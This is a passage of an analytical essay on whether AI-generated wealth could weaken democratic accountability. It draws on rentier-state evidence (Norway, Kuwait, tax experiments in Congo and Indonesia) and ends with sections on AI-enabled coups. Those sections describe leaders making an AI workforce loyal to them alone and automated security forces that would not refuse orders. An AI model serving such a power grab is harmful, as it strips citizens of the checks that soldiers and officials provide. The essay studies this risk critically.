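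Paz-Sawicki and Herman suggest that gas made existing problems worse, but they do not claim to have proved that it caused this decline. They name other causes, including the occupation of the Palestinian territories and rising ultra-nationalism. Some Israelis saw the gas decision differently. The journalist Amiram Barkat, in *From Fantasy to Heated Debate, From Disenchantment to Acceptance* (2016), called the plan the product of a democratic and even-handed process.

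Gas did not free Israel's government from relying on taxpayers. Haytayan and Toroskainen's *Case study: Israel* reports that resource rents were only 0.3 per cent of GDP, based on 2015 indicators. If gas harmed Israeli democracy, it did so through companies that used their money to influence regulators and the press. AI companies could do the same long before any government depended on their profits for revenue, and good institutions at the start would not necessarily stop them.

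### Few successes, and work that oil still needed

Norway and Botswana are famous because they succeeded, and it is easy to find something in a successful country's past that seems to explain its success. An observer in 1975 might well have chosen Venezuela as the model. It lived largely on oil and had held competitive elections since 1958, at a time when dictators ruled most of South America. Its democracy later broke down under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Defenders of path dependence can answer that Venezuela had oil decades before it had democracy, but they are also explaining the outcome in hindsight.

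A fairer test would choose countries by what they were like before the money came, as Masi and Ricciuti did, but that leaves very few cases. Hardly any country was a secure democracy when it found oil and then earned enough from it that it could have stopped taxing its people. Norway comes closest, but it kept taxing its people.

Norway also kept needing its people to work. Between 1970 and 2006, the share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65 to 80 per cent, largely because more women took jobs. Oil money helped by funding jobs in public services. Mehlum and colleagues attribute Norway's fair sharing of resource wealth partly to its labour movement, which had grown with industry and pressed for a political system that would benefit ordinary people.

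AI that could do most jobs would weaken that kind of movement, because a strike has little force when the employer does not need the workers. It would also remove the everyday reliance on wages and contracts that, according to Aytaç and colleagues, gives people a stake in impartial government. Norway's history is good evidence that a democracy can survive a large new source of income while most adults work and pay taxes, but no oil state offers evidence of what happens to a democracy when their work is no longer needed.

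## What besides taxes makes governments answer to citizens?

Norway kept taxing its people after it found oil, so its history cannot show how much taxation helped keep its government accountable. Researchers can test part of the question with experiments. They compare people whom a government taxes with people it does not, or tell people different things about where public money comes from, and then record who complains, signs a petition or goes to a meeting.

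### Do taxes make people demand more?

The best evidence that taxes make governments answer to citizens comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors door to door for the first time to register property owners and collect property tax. It chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods they would visit, so Weigel (2020) could measure the effect in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*. The share of owners who paid was 11.6 per cent in the visited neighbourhoods and 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Residents of the visited neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or hand in a written evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 per cent. They took this seriously, since taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

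Within the visited neighbourhoods, people who paid were no more likely to take part than people who did not. Participation depended instead on whether the collectors had registered someone. Many who spoke at the meetings treated the tax as something to bargain with, much as in the original form of the fiscal contract. One asked why people should pay when the government did nothing about the erosion threatening their neighbourhoods.

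In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) simulated a tax in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. Canvassers visited 1,863 people and paid them for their time. One group received 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and heard how much of the district's budget came from natural resources and central government grants. The other received 14,000 rupiah, had to hand back 4,000 as a pretend tax, and heard how much of the budget came from taxes. The taxed group was about five percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and about six points more likely to send a postcard asking the government to do better.

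Paler also showed some people in both groups how the district spent its money. Only about 30 per cent went directly on programmes and services for citizens. People in the untaxed group cared as much about this as people in the taxed group, so publishing clear accounts might have some of the same effect on accountability as taxation.

In a study in Ghana and Uganda, people told that public money would come from taxes were no more likely to act to hold their government accountable than people told it would come from oil or foreign aid. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, interviewed 3,653 Ghanaians and 3,186 Ugandans and told each of them that a large sum would come from one of these sources. They then invited them to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, and to give part of their interview payment to a watchdog group. About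 60 per cent signed and roughly half gave money.

The results may differ because people in Ghana and Uganda only heard about taxes, while people in Congo and Indonesia were asked for money. The type of tax may matter too. Most Ghanaians and Ugandans pay tax mainly through the prices of goods, where it is easy to overlook. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared countries and found that taxation was linked to accountability mainly where the taxes were direct, such as income tax.

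People may also care about public money they didn't contribute. In experiments reported in *Owning It*, Ugandans and Ghanaians demanded more of their governments when they felt that public money belonged to them, whatever its source. Citizens who thought of AI profits as national property might therefore watch them as closely as they watch taxes.

The Algerian evidence is also weaker than it first appeared. The published version of Kubinec and Milner's study, from 2024, covers 9,721 people. The government's ratings rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and average willingness to protest did not change. The contrast between rich and poor was large, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and call it exploratory.

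### What governments do in return

All four experiments measured what citizens ask for, but the fiscal contract also requires the ruler to give them something. In Kananga the new tax brought in just under 5 per cent of the province's revenue, so officials could have ignored the meetings without risking much revenue. De la Cuesta and colleagues put similar questions to about 500 current and former members of parliament, who saw little difference between taxes, oil and aid. If politicians don't expect more scrutiny of tax money, they have less reason to handle it more carefully.

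Lucie Gadenne's study of Brazilian municipalities, which Kubinec and Milner cite, found that they tended to put extra tax revenue into public goods such as education but spent extra grants on projects of their own choosing. This evidence of how governments behaved is better support for the rentier argument, though it concerns public services rather than citizens' say in government.

None of these experiments took place in a rich, long-established democracy, and none removed a tax. They support the claim that asking people for money leads some of them to demand more of government, but they do not show that people who already have a say would stop using it if the government stopped taxing them.

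### Votes for people who paid little tax

Many governments first restricted the vote with property or tax qualifications, as we would expect if taxation were the main source of representation, but they later extended it much further. India gave the vote to every adult in its 1950 constitution, when fewer than one in a hundred Indians paid income tax. Britain's electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million in 1918, and only a few million of those voters paid income tax. Swiss women, on the other hand, paid taxes for generations before Swiss men let them vote in national elections in 1971.

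Defenders of the fiscal contract can answer that poor people paid tax on tea, tobacco and salt. But in Bates and Lien's model, a ruler bargains with people who can withhold their money, and a tax on tea is hard to withhold except by buying less tea.

Other pressures explain these cases better. Indian nationalists had demanded votes for all adults for decades because they believed citizens of a free country should be equal. In Britain, the First World War was a major pressure. The 1918 law let men who had served vote at 19 instead of 21 and barred most conscientious objectors from voting for five years. But the link between service and votes was loose, because the law still denied the vote to women under 30, who had done much of the work in the munitions factories.

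The economists Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise fear of revolt. A frightened elite can offer the poor money, but the poor know the elite may take it back once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the offer more believable, because they can defend their gains at elections.

Once people have the vote, politicians need their support wherever the government's revenue comes from. Most pensioners, for example, no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet governments hesitate to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. Since 2011, Britain has usually raised its state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average wage growth or 2.5 per cent. The comparison has limits, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and will want the same treatment, and an economy run by AI might have few such workers.

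### Kuwait

Kuwait is a closer test of whether people can keep a say when their government needs neither their taxes nor much of their work. Foreigners do most of the country's private-sector jobs, and oil's share of government revenue rose from 89 to 93 per cent between the 2003–04 and 2007–08 financial years, according to *Kuwait: Rentierism Revisited* (al Khouri, 2008). Yet 70 per cent of voters turned out for the May 2008 election, and the parliament summoned ministers to answer questions about possible corruption. Kuwait was not a full democracy, since the emir chose the prime minister and the ruling family had final authority, but its parliament had far more influence than the rentier argument predicts.

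In May 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended parliament and seven articles of the constitution for up to four years. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* links the decision mainly to years of deadlock between parliament and government. The decree gave lawmaking power to the emir and his government and left no clear way to restore parliament, according to International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024).

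A ruler who needed taxes would have found it harder to keep the assembly suspended than Kuwait's emir, who has oil revenue. Charles I of England, for example, had to recall Parliament in 1640 to pay for a war with Scotland. Still, Kuwait's assembly returned after earlier emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986. The second return followed Iraq's invasion in 1990, when the exiled ruling family wanted Kuwaitis' loyalty and promised to restore the constitution. Kuwaitis' influence came from something other than taxes and lasted for decades, but it depended on how much the ruling family needed their support at the time.

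### Would a rich government stay generous?

Critics of the intelligence curse point out that governments look after people for reasons other than money. Officials have families and home towns, and many believe in public service or want to be remembered well. Even weak motives could be enough in a very rich economy, because supporting people would take a smaller share of income. A country that spends 20 per cent of its income on pensions, health care and benefits could provide the same support for 2 per cent if AI made it ten times richer, and even an indifferent ruler might pay that to avoid trouble.

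This is a good reply to the prediction that governments will neglect their citizens, but a government can be generous and still unaccountable, as Oman's was. Goodwill also depends on who holds office, and people without power cannot replace a cruel ruler with a kinder one.

Critics add that taking away a benefit is harder than never granting it. Fuel subsidies in oil states partly support this. When Nigeria ended its petrol subsidy in January 2012, unions called a general strike, and the government restored part of the subsidy within weeks. When Iran raised petrol prices by at least half in November 2019, security forces killed hundreds of protesters and the increase stayed. Nigerians kept part of their benefit largely because their unions could stop the economy. Drago and Laine doubt that concessions would last once people lost that kind of leverage, and these cases give some reason to agree.

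### Could AI weaken the other sources too?

Some writers had noticed by 2021 that Acemoglu and Robinson's theory has a troubling implication for AI. The theory holds that industrial owners had less to fear from voters than landowners did, because a government can divide an estate more easily than a factory. Industrial owners also gained from educated workers, and refusing reform was riskier for them because workers lived close together in cities and states needed mass armies.

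Automation could reverse each of these conditions. Owners would no longer gain from schools or lose from strikes. If most people lived on welfare while owners lived on investments, demands to redistribute wealth might become more radical, giving owners more reason to resist democracy.

The theory explains why elites accept democracy better than it explains how they would abolish it. To end elections in an established democracy, elites would have to agree among themselves and then overcome any resistance from judges, officials and soldiers. The danger that they succeed is therefore much greater if AI has already replaced the people in those jobs.

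In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated security forces would not refuse in this way. They also worry that courts may protect people less if AI systems write and interpret laws that people cannot understand. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. It warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, including in an established democracy.

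Oil money can pay soldiers but can't replace them, and soldiers may change sides. Gulf rulers have tried to reduce this risk by hiring foreigners. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion for putting down revolts. If AI could replace soldiers and officials altogether, the comparison with oil would understate the danger that governments stop answering to citizens.

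Rulers may find it harder than they hope to replace their subordinates with AI. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued this in *Foreign Affairs*, and Gunitsky (2026) summarises the argument in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* Dictators have usually preferred loyal subordinates to able ones, because an able general can also lead a coup. AI seems to offer ability without that risk, but engineers have to build, maintain and retrain it, and the ruler cannot judge their work. The engineers could hide a threat or delay a warning until a rival had taken over.

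Officials can resist too. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to drop it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. People must also still arrest those whom surveillance identifies, and Jie (Jason) Lian argues in the *Journal of Democracy* (October 2026) that rulers will continue to depend on enforcers who can shirk or disobey.

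Countries that rent their AI can also be cut off by the supplier's government. The United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government's operations to AI agents within two years, but the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will run its largest data centre. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order.

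These obstacles would shrink if AI systems learned to maintain themselves, which Gunitsky does not expect in the foreseeable future. While the obstacles last, they protect ordinary citizens only if the engineers and enforcers side with those citizens. A ruler who depends on a few thousand engineers has good reason to please them, but no new reason to please anyone else. For example, when Russia drafted men to fight in Ukraine in September 2022, it gave IT workers waivers.
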